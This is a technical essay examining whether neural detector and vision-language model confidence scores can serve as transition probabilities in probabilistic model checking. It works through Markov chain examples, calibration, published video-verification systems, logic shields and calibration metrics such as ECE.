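# Whether detector confidence scores can serve as probabilities in probabilistic model checking

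## What do a model checker and a detector each mean by a probability?

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to meet a requirement. An engineer writes a model of the system that gives a probability for every step decided by chance, states the requirement in a formal language, and runs a program that calculates the probability that the requirement holds. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces some of the earliest work to the 1980s, when the main aim was to establish that randomised algorithms were correct. The probabilities in a model of a randomised algorithm come from the algorithm's design. For example, if the programmer makes the algorithm flip a fair coin to choose between two branches, it takes each branch half the time.

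Robots and driver-assistance systems have changed where a model's probabilities come from. A car that brakes for pedestrians relies on a neural detector, a network trained on labelled images to find objects in a camera picture, and nobody designed the detector's error rate. The detector does attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each output. Some verification systems write this score straight into the model because it looks like a probability, is available for every frame, and a model checker accepts any number between 0 and 1. Whether this is valid depends on what the score and the model's probability each mean.

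### A car, a pedestrian and four states

The simplest model in probabilistic model checking is the Markov chain. It consists of a set of states and the probabilities of moving from each state to the next, which depend only on the current state. Each state has labels for the propositions that are true in it, such as "a pedestrian is in the lane".

In a simple model, a car drives towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The car has time for two looks at the road in the state Far, and for one in the state Near. At each look, the detector reports the pedestrian with probability 0.9. If it does, the car brakes in time and moves to the state Stopped. If it misses the pedestrian, the car moves from Far to Near, or from Near to Collision. Stopped and Collision are final states. Here, 0.9 means that the detector reports a pedestrian in 90% of the looks at which one is in the lane.

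PRISM, one of the two best-known probabilistic model checkers, has a small modelling language for such chains. Following the syntax in the manual of PRISM, the car looks like this:

```
dtmc
const double p = 0.9;      // chance of a report at each look
module car
  s : [0..3] init 0;       // 0 Far, 1 Near, 2 Stopped, 3 Collision
  [] s=0 -> p:(s'=2) + 1-p:(s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> p:(s'=2) + 1-p:(s'=3);
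  [] s>1 -> true;
endmodule
label "stopped" = s=2;
label "collision" = s=3;
```

Each command gives a condition, then the possible next states with their probabilities. The problem discussed below is in the second line, where someone has to supply a value for p.

The requirement also needs a language, because "safe" is a claim about a whole run, not one moment. PRISM's *The P operator*, a page of the same manual, defines the temporal operators for such claims. "Always" (G) holds on a run if its proposition is true in every state. "Eventually" (F) holds if its proposition is true in at least one state. "Until" (U) joins two propositions, and *a* U *b* holds if *b* is true in some state and *a* is true in every state before that one. Any of these operators can have a step limit, so F<=1 "stopped" means that the car has stopped within one step.

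The natural requirement for the car is "always no collision". Its satisfaction probability is the total probability of the runs that meet it. The run Far, Stopped has probability 0.9 and the run Far, Near, Stopped has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the total is 0.99. The only other run, Far, Near, Collision, has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. "Eventually stopped" and "no collision until stopped" also have probability 0.99, but only because every run of this chain ends in one of the two final states. A car that idled in Far forever would satisfy "always no collision" without stopping. With the step limit, "stopped within one step" has probability 0.9.

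### How the tools get the number

Listing runs is hopeless for a model of any size, so the tools solve equations instead. Write $x_s$ for the probability, starting from state $s$, of reaching Stopped without a collision. Then $x$ is 1 in Stopped and 0 in Collision, and everywhere else

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{s'}$$

where $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. For the car this gives $x_{Near} = 0.9$ and $x_{Far} = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, as before.

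When a model contains a loop, a state's probability can depend on itself. Suppose a miss in Far sometimes leaves the car in Far because it is moving slowly, so that it stays there with probability 0.04 and moves to Near with probability 0.06. Now $x_{Far} = 0.9 + 0.04\,x_{Far} + 0.06 \times 0.9$, which solves to 0.99375. A computer can reach the same value by starting both unknowns at zero and applying the equations repeatedly, which gives 0.9, then 0.99, 0.9936, 0.993744 and so on. PRISM's *Solution methods and options* describes many of the tool's methods as iterative in this sense. They compute successive approximations and stop when the values settle, which by default means a change of less than 10⁻⁶ between rounds. A small change between rounds does not guarantee that the remaining error is equally small, so stricter methods approach the answer from above and below at once. In most cases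 the difference is around the sixth decimal and will not matter much here.

An engineer may not know the probability of every step. For example, the road at Near may be wet, in which case the car stops in time with probability only 0.6 even with a working detector, but the engineer has no figure for how often it rains. A Markov decision process (MDP) can include both the wet and the dry case without assigning them probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the open-source model checker Storm, defines an MDP as a finite set of states with an initial state, a set of actions, a function that gives each state and available action a probability distribution over next states, and a labelling of states with propositions. A Markov chain is then an MDP with one action per state. A rule for picking actions, called a policy, turns the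 MDP back into a chain, and Storm computes the lowest and highest satisfaction probability over all policies. For the car, the lowest is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, when the road is wet, and the highest is 0.99, when it is dry.

An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper bound, and represents every MDP whose probabilities fit inside the bounds and sum to one. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) shows that in PRISM's language the modeller types an interval in place of a number. If the engineer can defend only the claim that p lies between 0.7 and 0.95, the commands for Far and Near get [0.7,0.95] for a report and [0.05,0.3] for a miss. The worst case is then 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 and the best 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975. The definition in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also requires every transition that exists to have a lower bound above zero, so that the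 set of possible moves stays the same whichever values one picks. The interval for a miss therefore can't include zero to allow for a perfect detector.

### A precise answer to the wrong question

A model checker calculates a probability from the numbers in the model, without checking those numbers against real driving. If the detector reports only 70% of pedestrians but the engineer has entered 0.9 for p, the real chance of a collision in the four-state chain is 0.09 and the computed chance is 0.01. The result is too low by a factor of nine, even though it is the correct solution of the model's equations to six decimal places. That precision doesn't measure how accurate p is.

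A small error in an input probability can change the result a great deal, depending on the model. Volk and colleagues use the example of a children's board game in which players throw a die to collect fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The model has about 22,500 states, and with a fair die the best strategy wins with probability 0.6314. When the chance of each face can vary by 1/36 around 1/6, the winning probability ranges from 0.4315 to 0.7961. They remark that this small change in the die has a much larger effect than the player's strategy. An input error of under three percentage points moves the answer by up to twenty, whereas the default solver precision is 10⁻⁶. The die is thrown many times per game, so the error can affect the result repeatedly, as it can with a camera that delivers several frames a second.

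*Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) states that exact transition probabilities are often impossible to determine and that verification results are often highly sensitive to changes in them.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, found the same thing in a more realistic version of the braking car. They studied an emergency braking system in the driving simulator CARLA, with the object detector YOLO11 and a stationary car as the obstacle. Their requirement was an "always" property, that the distance to the obstacle stays above 5 metres. From 500 drives at constant speed they gathered 181,000 detector outputs and counted how often the detector found the obstacle at each range of distances. One of the models they compared used these frequencies as transition probabilities. It left some choices in the car's motion open,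 so the model checker returned a range of safety probabilities and not a single value. When they ran the braking system itself 500 times, it crashed in 330 of the runs, and the range computed from the frequencies never contained the true safety probability, however finely they divided up the distance. Cleaveland and colleagues attributed such failures to ignoring that the frequencies are estimates from finite data and that detection changes with distance inside each range. I take this as a warning about how good a model checker's inputs must be, since these frequencies had at least been counted against the truth, and a confidence score has not.

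### What a detector outputs

An object detector turns an image into a list of boxes, each with coordinates, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The raw list is long and mostly useless, so the software merges boxes that overlap heavily and drops those that score below a threshold, often between 0.25 and 0.5. The car's controller usually receives only the remaining boxes. A frame with no remaining boxes gives no score for the proposition "a pedestrian is in the lane", and a frame with three gives three scores, so someone must choose a rule for turning boxes into a single value, such as taking the highest pedestrian score among the boxes in the lane.

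The score itself starts as a logit, an unbounded number that the last layer of the network computes for each class. When the classes exclude one another, the usual next step is the softmax function, which turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

With logits of 4.0 for pedestrian, 1.5 for cyclist and 0.5 for background, the exponentials are about 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, and dividing each by their sum gives scores of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Many detectors instead treat each class as a separate yes-or-no matter and apply the sigmoid function to its logit,

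$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which maps a logit of 2.2 to 0.90. Sigmoid scores for different classes need not sum to one.

Both functions return numbers between 0 and 1 for any input. Even an untrained network with random weights produces softmax scores that are positive and sum to one. The scores therefore follow the arithmetic of probability by construction, which is no evidence that they match the frequency of any event.

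Doubling the three logits above raises the pedestrian score from 0.90 to 0.99, and halving them lowers it to 0.68. With each score as p in the braking chain, the computed chance of a collision is about 1 in 10 for the halved logits, 1 in 100 for the original ones and 1 in 17,000 for the doubled ones. An engineer could not choose between these figures by testing accuracy alone, because the ranking of the classes is the same in all three cases and a classifier that picks the top class is equally accurate in each.

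A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. At each position it computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into a distribution over the next token. If the model is given a frame and asked whether a pedestrian is in the lane, the probability of the token "yes" can serve as a confidence score. In *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification*, Sharan, Choi and colleagues (2024) use True or False answers instead. They multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, rescale the result, and use it to build a Markov chain for Storm.

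If one samples answers from the model without altering its distribution, a "yes" with a token probability of 0.9 will come up in about 90% of the samples. This is how often the model gives that answer, not how often such scenes contain pedestrians. The score also depends on how the answer is worded. A one-token answer with probability 0.9 scores 0.9, while an answer of three tokens with probability 0.9 each scores 0.73, even if the two mean the same thing.

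### What training rewards

Classifier training gives good reason to hope that scores match frequencies anyway. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is $-\ln q_y$, where $q_y$ is the score for the correct class. The loss is 0.105 when that score is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Suppose now that among images of a certain kind a pedestrian is present in a fraction $\pi$, and that the network gives all of them the same score $q$. The average loss is

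$$-\pi \ln q - (1-\pi)\ln(1-q).$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ is zero only at $q = \pi$, which is the minimum, so the best score is the true frequency. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. With such a loss, a network with unlimited data and perfect optimisation would output the real conditional frequencies for the population it trained on.

Actual training falls short of that ideal, partly because the training set is finite and each image in it has one fixed label. A large network can learn to classify nearly all of those images correctly, then lower the loss further by enlarging its logits. In the softmax example, doubling the logits cuts the loss on a correctly labelled pedestrian from 0.106 to 0.008. Hardly any training images are misclassified, so there are few errors to offset this gain. On new images the network may still be wrong one time in ten.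 A score of 0.99 would then give an average loss of 0.47, compared with 0.33 for a score of 0.9, but the training loss doesn't include new images. Designers also change the loss on purpose, for instance by giving rare classes or hard examples more weight, and the scores that minimize a reweighted loss generally differ from the frequencies in the original data.

A given detector's scores may still be right, but that is not guaranteed and has to be checked by measurement.

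### Calibration, and the question it leaves

The property to measure is calibration. A score is calibrated if, for every value $s$ that it takes,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = s) = s.$$

If a detector is calibrated, 80% of the boxes it scores at 0.8 are correct. A box normally counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the real object by at least an agreed amount, and a proposition counts as correct if it is true. This percentage refers to a population of cases, such as all frames from a certain camera in a certain city, and the definition is meaningless until that population is specified. A test set rarely holds many cases with exactly the same score, so researchers group similar scores and compare each group's average score with the fraction of its cases that are correct.

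Calibration is the most obvious way to connect the two meanings of probability. In the braking chain, 0.9 means that a certain event follows a certain state 90% of the time. The detector's 0.9 is the output of a normalising function, and calibration would turn it into an estimate of how often a certain kind of output is correct. Both numbers would then be frequencies, but possibly of different events in different populations. The question is therefore when a confidence score can be used as a probability in a probabilistic model and, when it can't, which number should be used instead and with what guarantee.

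## Where do existing systems put scores into probabilistic models?

Researchers already use a network's scores as probabilities in probabilistic models, most openly in video search. For example, a dash cam's owner may want to find every clip in which the car failed to brake for a pedestrian. A detector can find pedestrians in single frames, and temporal logic can express the rule about braking. Connecting the two requires a model of the video, and the detector's scores are the obvious source for its probabilities.

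In *Specification-Driven Video Search via Foundation Models and Formal Verification*, Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2023) built a Markov chain from one recorded video, or video automaton for short. They objected that an earlier system treated every image classification as correct. In such a system, one misclassified frame can reverse the verdict without any warning in the output. When the chain includes confidence scores, an uncertain frame can affect the result without deciding it.

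### From a score to a transition

The user states a rule in English, such as "never show faces". GPT-4 picks out the noun phrases as propositions and writes the temporal formula, here "always not faces". The software samples video frames at regular intervals. Grounded-SAM, a detector that accepts object names as text, gives each proposition a confidence score in each frame.

Yang and colleagues did not put this score into the chain as it stood. They first ran Grounded-SAM on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, sorted the detections by score and computed the fraction of correct ones in each range. A logistic curve fitted to these fractions is their recalibration:

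$$M(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-50(x-0.56)}}$$

A score of 0.56 maps to 0.5. A score of 0.52 is 0.04 below that midpoint, so it maps to $1/(1+e^{2})$, about 0.12, and a score of 0.60 maps to about 0.88. Both scores look slightly better than even, but a detection scored 0.52 is probably wrong and one scored 0.60 is probably right. According to the fitted curve, using the raw 0.52 as a probability would have overstated the share of correct detections on ImageNet by a factor of more than four. Using a raw 0.70 would have understated it, since detections at that level were almost always right.

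The curve is so steep that, near the midpoint, a change of 0.01 in the score moves the probability by about 0.12. A score that varies between 0.54 and 0.58 from frame to frame therefore moves the probability between 0.27 and 0.73. The probability is within 0.02 of 0 for scores below 0.48 and within 0.02 of 1 for scores above 0.64.

Yang and colleagues then set the probability to exactly 1 for scores of 0.64 and above and to exactly 0 for scores of 0.38 and below, because accuracy on ImageNet was consistently one above 0.64 and consistently zero below 0.38. They did this to make the chain smaller, since a state with probability zero can be left out. The change in the number is small (the curve gives 0.98 at 0.64), but it can have a large effect on the result. A single frame with a face score of 0.65 now gives "always not faces" a probability of exactly zero, whatever the other frames contain.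 A run of correct detections also doesn't prove that errors never happen, since a detector that is wrong 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right.

Each frame gets one state for every combination of truth values, so two propositions need four states and ten need 1,024. A state's probability is the product of its propositions' probabilities, using one minus the probability for each false proposition. If "pedestrian" scores 0.60 and "red light" scores 0.52 in one frame, the state with a pedestrian and no red light has probability 0.60 × 0.48 = 0.288.

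| State | Recalibrated scores | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and red light | 0.105 | 0.312 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.776 | 0.288 |
| Red light only | 0.014 | 0.208 |
| Neither | 0.105 | 0.192 |

If the scores in the next frame are 0.66 and 0.36, the cut-offs turn them into 1 and 0, and "pedestrian only" is the only state left. For this two-frame video, Storm would compute the probability of "eventually red light" as 0.12 with recalibrated scores and as 1 − 0.48 × 0.64, or 0.69, with raw scores. Yang and colleagues add a video to the search results when its satisfaction probability exceeds 0.5, so they would return this clip only if the chain used raw scores.

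The probability of moving to a given state in the next frame is the same from every state in the current frame. A pedestrian in frame 7 therefore does not change the probability of a pedestrian in frame 8. This assumption matters a good deal in long videos.

### What the tests measured

In a first demonstration, Storm calculated a probability of 0.7% for "always not faces" on a college's introductory video from YouTube, and the system left the video out. The system accepted a driving clip because it satisfied three traffic rules with probabilities of 100%, 73% and 100%, all above 50%.

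Yang and colleagues ran a larger test on HMDB-51, a dataset of short clips of people that other researchers had annotated for gender, skin colour and nudity. The rules were about privacy, for example "never reveal gender". With the threshold at 0.5, about 90% of the returned videos satisfied the rules (the precision), and the search found over 80% of the videos that did (the recall). On NuScenes, a driving dataset, they grouped images into clips of ten and wrote rules such as "whenever there is a bicycle there is a human". Precision was around 95% and recall was again above 80%.

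These are good search results, but they mainly test a yes-or-no decision. If 90% of the returned videos are correct, precision is the same whether the system gave each one a probability of 0.99 or 0.9. Yang and colleagues came closer to testing the probabilities themselves. They divided the satisfaction probabilities into twenty equal bands and computed the precision within each, which is in effect a calibration check on the model checker's output. That is the right thing to check, but later papers in this line mostly use other measures. Yang and colleagues described the gaps between their results and the ideal as small and expected better vision-language models to close them.

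The curve is so steep that the chain is almost deterministic outside a band of scores 0.16 wide. For many frames, this test therefore checks only whether the detector's score fell on the correct side of about 0.56, and a detector can pass even if the values inside the band are badly off.

Yang and colleagues also state that they assume the detector performs consistently on data outside its training set, which lets them apply a calibration from ImageNet to video. They fitted one curve on photographs and used it for faces in college videos, people in action clips and trucks seen from a moving car. Whether the calibration holds on these videos is an empirical question, and their search results support it only indirectly. In addition, a detection on ImageNet counted as correct when the detected object matched the photograph's label, whereas the chain needs the probability that a statement about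 the whole frame is true.

### The systems that followed

Sandeep Chinchali of the University of Texas at Austin is an author of the 2023 paper and of the five discussed next. The six papers' shared design is not independent confirmation, because they all come from one research group and its collaborators.

In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding*, Choi, Goel and colleagues (2024) presented NSVS-TL, which searches long videos for scenes. They fitted a separate logistic curve to recalibrate each detector's scores and chose the cut-offs empirically. The software extends an automaton as frames arrive, but skips a frame if, for instance, any proposition in it has a recalibrated score of zero. Once Storm finds that the formula is satisfied, the software stores the frames as a scene and starts a new automaton.

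Skipping frames changes what the probabilities refer to, since "always" now covers only the frames that were kept. It is also unclear what the probabilities refer to in Choi and colleagues' illustrative example, where a frame shows children alone with probability 0.62, children and a school-zone sign with 0.14, and the sign alone with 0.24. These add up to one, so a frame with neither has probability zero, although multiplying uncertain scores would always give it a positive probability. The drawing may just be simplified. If the software drops the empty state and rescales the others, then 0.62 is the probability of children alone *given that* at least one of the two is present, which a reader of the chain would not assume.

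Choi and colleagues also ran the same logic on top of different detectors. For the pattern "A until B" on Waymo's driving data, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.20 with the smallest version of the detector YOLOv8 and 0.83 with Mask R-CNN. On NuScenes, the scores were 0.17 and 0.64. Recalibration could not have closed this gap, because it changes the confidence scores of detections but cannot add objects that the detector missed. The logic did improve on GPT-4 reasoning over the same kind of frame-by-frame labels, beating it by 9 to 15% in F1 on complex events. It also held up on 40-minute videos, where GPT-4's performance had dropped sharply.

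Sharan and colleagues built NeuS-V to grade videos from a text-to-video model. It scores a vision-language model's answer by multiplying the answer's token probabilities. To choose a threshold for the scores, they assembled 40,000 image-caption pairs, some correct and some with a caption taken at random from another image. They asked the vision-language model whether each pair matched and kept the threshold that gave the most correct answers. This threshold separates yes from no, but it doesn't make statements scored at 0.8 true 80% of the time. The mismatched pairs are also easy to spot. A random caption might describe surfing under a photograph of a kitchen, whereas NeuS-V has to catch subtler errors, such as a cyclist who turns without signalling.

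After Storm computes the satisfaction probability, NeuS-V converts it to the fraction of a large sample of generated videos that have lower satisfaction probabilities. If 60% of the sample lies below 0.02, a satisfaction probability of 0.02 becomes a score of 0.6. NeuS-V then averages these scores over four aspects of the prompt. Sharan and colleagues call this step calibration too, but it compares videos with each other without checking whether they match their prompts. The result is a rank, which is fine for a benchmark but no longer estimates the chance that the video matches its prompt.

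The NeuS-V paper also compares two vision-language models as the source of the scores. Llama 3.2 stayed overconfident even after attempts to calibrate it, which the paper attributes to a heavy skew in the model's probabilities. The table gives the average NeuS-V score for each video generator and, in brackets, the correlation with human ratings. The last column comes from a separate test in which the better model received three frames at a time instead of one.

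| Video generator | Llama 3.2 11B, one frame | InternVL2-8B, one frame | InternVL2-8B, three frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-3 | 0.921 (0.15) | 0.859 (0.29) | 0.614 (0.48) |
| Pika | 0.660 (0.16) | 0.613 (0.51) | 0.409 (0.62) |
| T2V-Turbo-v2 | 0.730 (0.08) | 0.590 (0.34) | 0.417 (0.55) |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.785 (−0.02) | 0.715 (0.32) | 0.461 (0.54) |

Llama's scores are higher throughout and correlate less with human ratings, in one case not at all. Overconfidence may not fully explain the weaker correlation, because a model that is worse at recognising what is in a frame would also correlate less with those ratings, and this comparison can't separate the two causes. In the table, Gen-3's average ranges from 0.61 to 0.92, depending on which network supplies the scores and how many frames it receives. Only the human ratings give a reason to prefer one of these averages.

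Shah, Sharan and colleagues (2025), in *NeuS-QA*, turned the method to questions about long videos, such as what a woman adds to a bowl after the yogurt. A vision-language model answers yes or no for each proposition in each short window of frames, and they calibrate its yes and no logits on held-out data. Storm computes a satisfaction probability for the growing automaton, and the software passes this through another sigmoid,

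$$\hat F(c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(c-\tau)}},$$

where $\tau$ is a confidence threshold and $\gamma$ sets the steepness. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 10$, for example, a satisfaction probability of 0.7 becomes 0.88. When the result passes the threshold, the software cuts out the matching segment and gives it to a vision-language model, which answers the question.

This raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-VL from 50% to 60% on questions about the order of events in LongVideoBench, a benchmark with videos of up to an hour. But correct answers are a weak test of the probabilities. Shah and colleagues found that their segments led to more correct answers than those human annotators had marked as relevant, 59% against 52%. They attribute this to useful context around the event. If so, a segment can lead to a correct answer without being the one the formula was meant to find.

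*We'll Fix it in Post* (Choi, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuS-E, which uses the satisfaction probability to repair generated videos. NeuS-E sets one proposition's score to 1.0 in every frame, recomputes the probability, and repeats this for each proposition. It treats the proposition with the largest gain as the weakest. Suppose a prompt needs three events in a row, with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. Their product is 0.072. Setting the second score to 1 raises it to 0.36, while setting the third to 1 raises it only to 0.18, so the software would regenerate the part of the video where the second event should happen. This use is less demanding of the scores, because it only needs the right proposition to rank first. However, the loop can stop when the NeuS-V score passes 0.7. NeuS-V is also one of the two measures that Choi and colleagues use to judge the repaired videos, so a gain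 on that measure is partly built in.

This is slow because the vision-language model has to process every proposition in every window. *RT-NeuS* (Liang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cut the average time per question from 550 seconds to 42. Part of the saving comes from a filter based on CLIP, a small model that measures how similar an image is to a text. Frames that resemble none of the propositions get a score of zero for all of them, and many near-duplicates reuse the scores of an earlier frame. On hour-long videos, the filter keeps about 26% of the frames. The other 74% enter the Markov chain with every proposition at probability zero, although the vision-language model never processed them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a relevant frame lost at this stage can't be recovered, so they set the filter cautiously. The sampling lowered accuracy by one percentage point, but a different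 change, returning several short segments instead of one long one, more than made up for it.

### What "formal guarantee" covers

The phrase "formal guarantees" recurs in this line of work. Yang and colleagues explain it in their conclusion as "probabilities above a certain threshold", so the guarantee is that Storm computed a number above 0.5 from the automaton. That is true and easy to verify, but it does not show whether the automaton matches the video.

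Shah and colleagues are more careful, describing the verifier as exact once the propositions are grounded, meaning that their truth in each frame is settled. They warn that a single missed detection can make it reject the right segment. Liang and colleagues claim that RT-NeuS preserves the formal guarantees of NeuS-QA. They are right in the narrow sense that the verifier is still exact once the propositions are grounded, even though RT-NeuS replaces most of the scores in a long video with zeros or copies.

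The guarantee also doesn't cover the translation of a question into a formula. One of Liang and colleagues' examples is the question of what a man uses tree branches for after he finds them and strips off the bark. Their formula for it reads "(eventually he finds them and eventually he debarks them) until he uses them". By the definition of "until", a video that opens with the man using the branches satisfies this formula at once, whether or not he ever finds or debarks any. The translation has lost the order that "after" specifies, and a model checker cannot restore it.

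For someone searching videos, the measured precision is more useful than the guarantee. It comes from comparing results with human annotations, and on material like HMDB-51 the user can expect about one wrong video in ten. A wrong result wastes a few seconds. The guarantee's wording becomes risky when the same construction is used to support a claim that a vehicle is safe, because readers will assume the guarantee applies to the actual road.

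### Scores as probabilities of logical facts

Logic programming has its own version of the same substitution. ProbLog is a language in which facts carry probabilities and rules derive conclusions from them. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of all combinations of facts from which it follows. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, added the neural predicate, a fact whose probability comes from the softmax output of a network. Their standard example adds two handwritten digits:

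```
nn(m_digit, [X], Y, [0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9]) :: digit(X,Y).
addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,X2), digit(Y,Y2), Z is X2+Y2.
```

The first line declares that the network `m_digit` takes an image X and gives a probability to each digit Y. The second defines the sum. Suppose the network gives the first image 0.8 for a 3 and 0.2 for a 5, and the second image 0.9 for a 4 and 0.1 for a 2. A sum of 7 can come from 3 + 4, with probability 0.72, or from 5 + 2, with probability 0.02, so DeepProbLog returns 0.74. It assumes the softmax scores are correct probabilities, as a model checker does with transition probabilities.

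The video systems build the logic on top of an already trained detector, whereas DeepProbLog can train the network through the logic, using pairs of images labelled only with their sum. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct sum, and its gradient flows back through the rules into the network. This is the cross-entropy loss applied to the sum, so there is the same reason as before to hope that the probability of a *sum* will match its frequency, and the same reasons why it may not.

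Training on sums doesn't guarantee correct scores for the individual digits. If every training pair consists of a 3 and a 4, with the label 7, a network can call every 3 a 4 and every 4 a 3, with scores close to 1, and still get every sum right. A larger mix of pairs rules out this particular swap, but training on conclusions still tests the facts only as far as the conclusions depend on them. Anyone who reuses the digit predicate in another program therefore has to check it again.

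### Scores that restrict an agent's actions

Probabilistic logic shields carry the idea into control. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A shield is a component that keeps the agent from unsafe actions. A conventional shield rules actions out on the basis of facts that it takes as certain, which is awkward if those facts come from a camera. Wen-Chi Yang, Marra, Rens and De Raedt (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, let the facts be uncertain. A ProbLog program combines sensor outputs with safety rules to give $P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)$, and the shield reweights the policy:

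$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

A car's policy might be to accelerate with probability 0.6 and brake with probability 0.4. Under the safety rule, accelerating towards a pedestrian ends in a crash with probability 0.9, and braking is always safe. If the detector's score for a pedestrian is 0.90, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.19. The shield then lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.6 to (0.6 × 0.19) / (0.6 × 0.19 + 0.4 × 1), or about 0.22.

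The score now affects behaviour directly. The shielded car would accelerate 37% of the time with the score of 0.68 that the halved logits gave earlier, and 14% of the time with the score of 0.99 from the doubled logits.

The shield's reweighted policy is also provably never less safe than the original. If $p$ is the safety of an action drawn from the original policy, that policy's overall safety is the average $E[p]$. The reweighted policy has safety $E[p^2]/E[p]$, which is at least $E[p]$ because the average of a square is never below the square of the average. In the example, safety rises from 0.51 to 0.82.

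Safety here means the $P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)$ that the program computes from the sensor scores. Suppose a pedestrian is in front of the car but the detector gives a score of 0.01. The program then rates accelerating as 99.1% safe, and the shield leaves the probability of accelerating almost unchanged, at 0.598. The theorem still holds, and the computed safety of the shielded policy is above 99%. Because the pedestrian is really there, the policy's actual probability of being safe under the same crash rule is 1 − 0.9 × 0.598, or 46%.

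## How far do raw scores lie from observed frequencies?

The misleading score of 0.01 in the shield example was invented, but researchers have compared the scores of many real detectors with observed frequencies. The average difference is often 0.1 or more, even on images similar to the training images, and raw scores can be too low as well as too high.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram plots this comparison. Outputs with similar scores are grouped into bins, and each bin is a point with its score on the horizontal axis and its fraction of correct outputs on the vertical axis. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) credits the diagram to a 1977 paper by Murphy and Winkler. The points of a calibrated detector lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, because the fraction of correct outputs is lower than the score, and points above it show underconfidence.

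Suppose a pedestrian detector returns 1,000 boxes with scores above 0.5, and a person checks each of them:

| Scores | Boxes | Average score | Correct boxes | Fraction correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.96 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

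All five points lie below the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the bin's share of the boxes:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.16 = 0.129$$

The average score is about 13 percentage points too high. The top bin is the worst for a model checker, because safety results often depend on the small chance of an error. A score of 0.96 implies an error probability of 0.04, but the observed error frequency is 0.20. The braking chain squares the error probability, so the computed chance of a collision would be 1 in 625 with the score and 1 in 25 with the observed frequency.

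### What a small ECE can hide

The ECE depends on how the scores are binned. Suppose 100 boxes score 0.62 and 80 of them are correct, while another 100 score 0.78 and only 60 are correct. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.18. With a single bin from 0.6 to 0.8, the average score is 0.70 and 70% of the boxes are correct, so the ECE is zero, even though the higher-scoring group is correct less often.

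Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because each holds too few boxes. Even if a detector is perfectly calibrated, ten boxes scored 0.8 will show an average gap of about 0.10 by chance. With a thousand boxes, the gap is about 0.01.

Errors can also cancel inside a bin of any width. For example, 200 boxes might all score 0.75, with 95 of the 100 boxes on nearby pedestrians correct and 55 of the 100 on distant ones. Overall, 75% are correct, so the gap is zero even though the detector is underconfident about nearby pedestrians and overconfident about distant ones. The ECE uses absolute values, so gaps in different bins cannot cancel, but their direction is lost. An ECE of 0.13 could come from scores that are too low or dangerously high.

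With several classes, the usual ECE checks only the class with the highest score. Suppose a classifier gives a group of images 0.6 for pedestrian, 0.3 for background and 0.1 for cyclist. If 60% of them show a pedestrian and the other 40% show a cyclist, the ECE is zero. A video automaton with a proposition for cyclists would then use 0.1 as the probability of a cyclist, although 40% of the images show one.

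The Brier score and log loss are older measures that don't use bins. The Brier score is the average of $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the score for a statement and $y$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Log loss is the cross-entropy loss from training, computed on test data. Both depend on how well the scores separate true statements from false ones, as well as on how close the scores are to observed frequencies. For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 frames contain a pedestrian. One detector gives every frame a score of 0.3. Another gives 0.99 to 300 frames, of which 270 contain a pedestrian, and 0.01 to the other 700, of which 30 do. The last row of the table replaces the second detector's scores with the observed fractions, 0.90 and 0.043.

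| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.286 |
| 0.90 or 0.043 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.221 |

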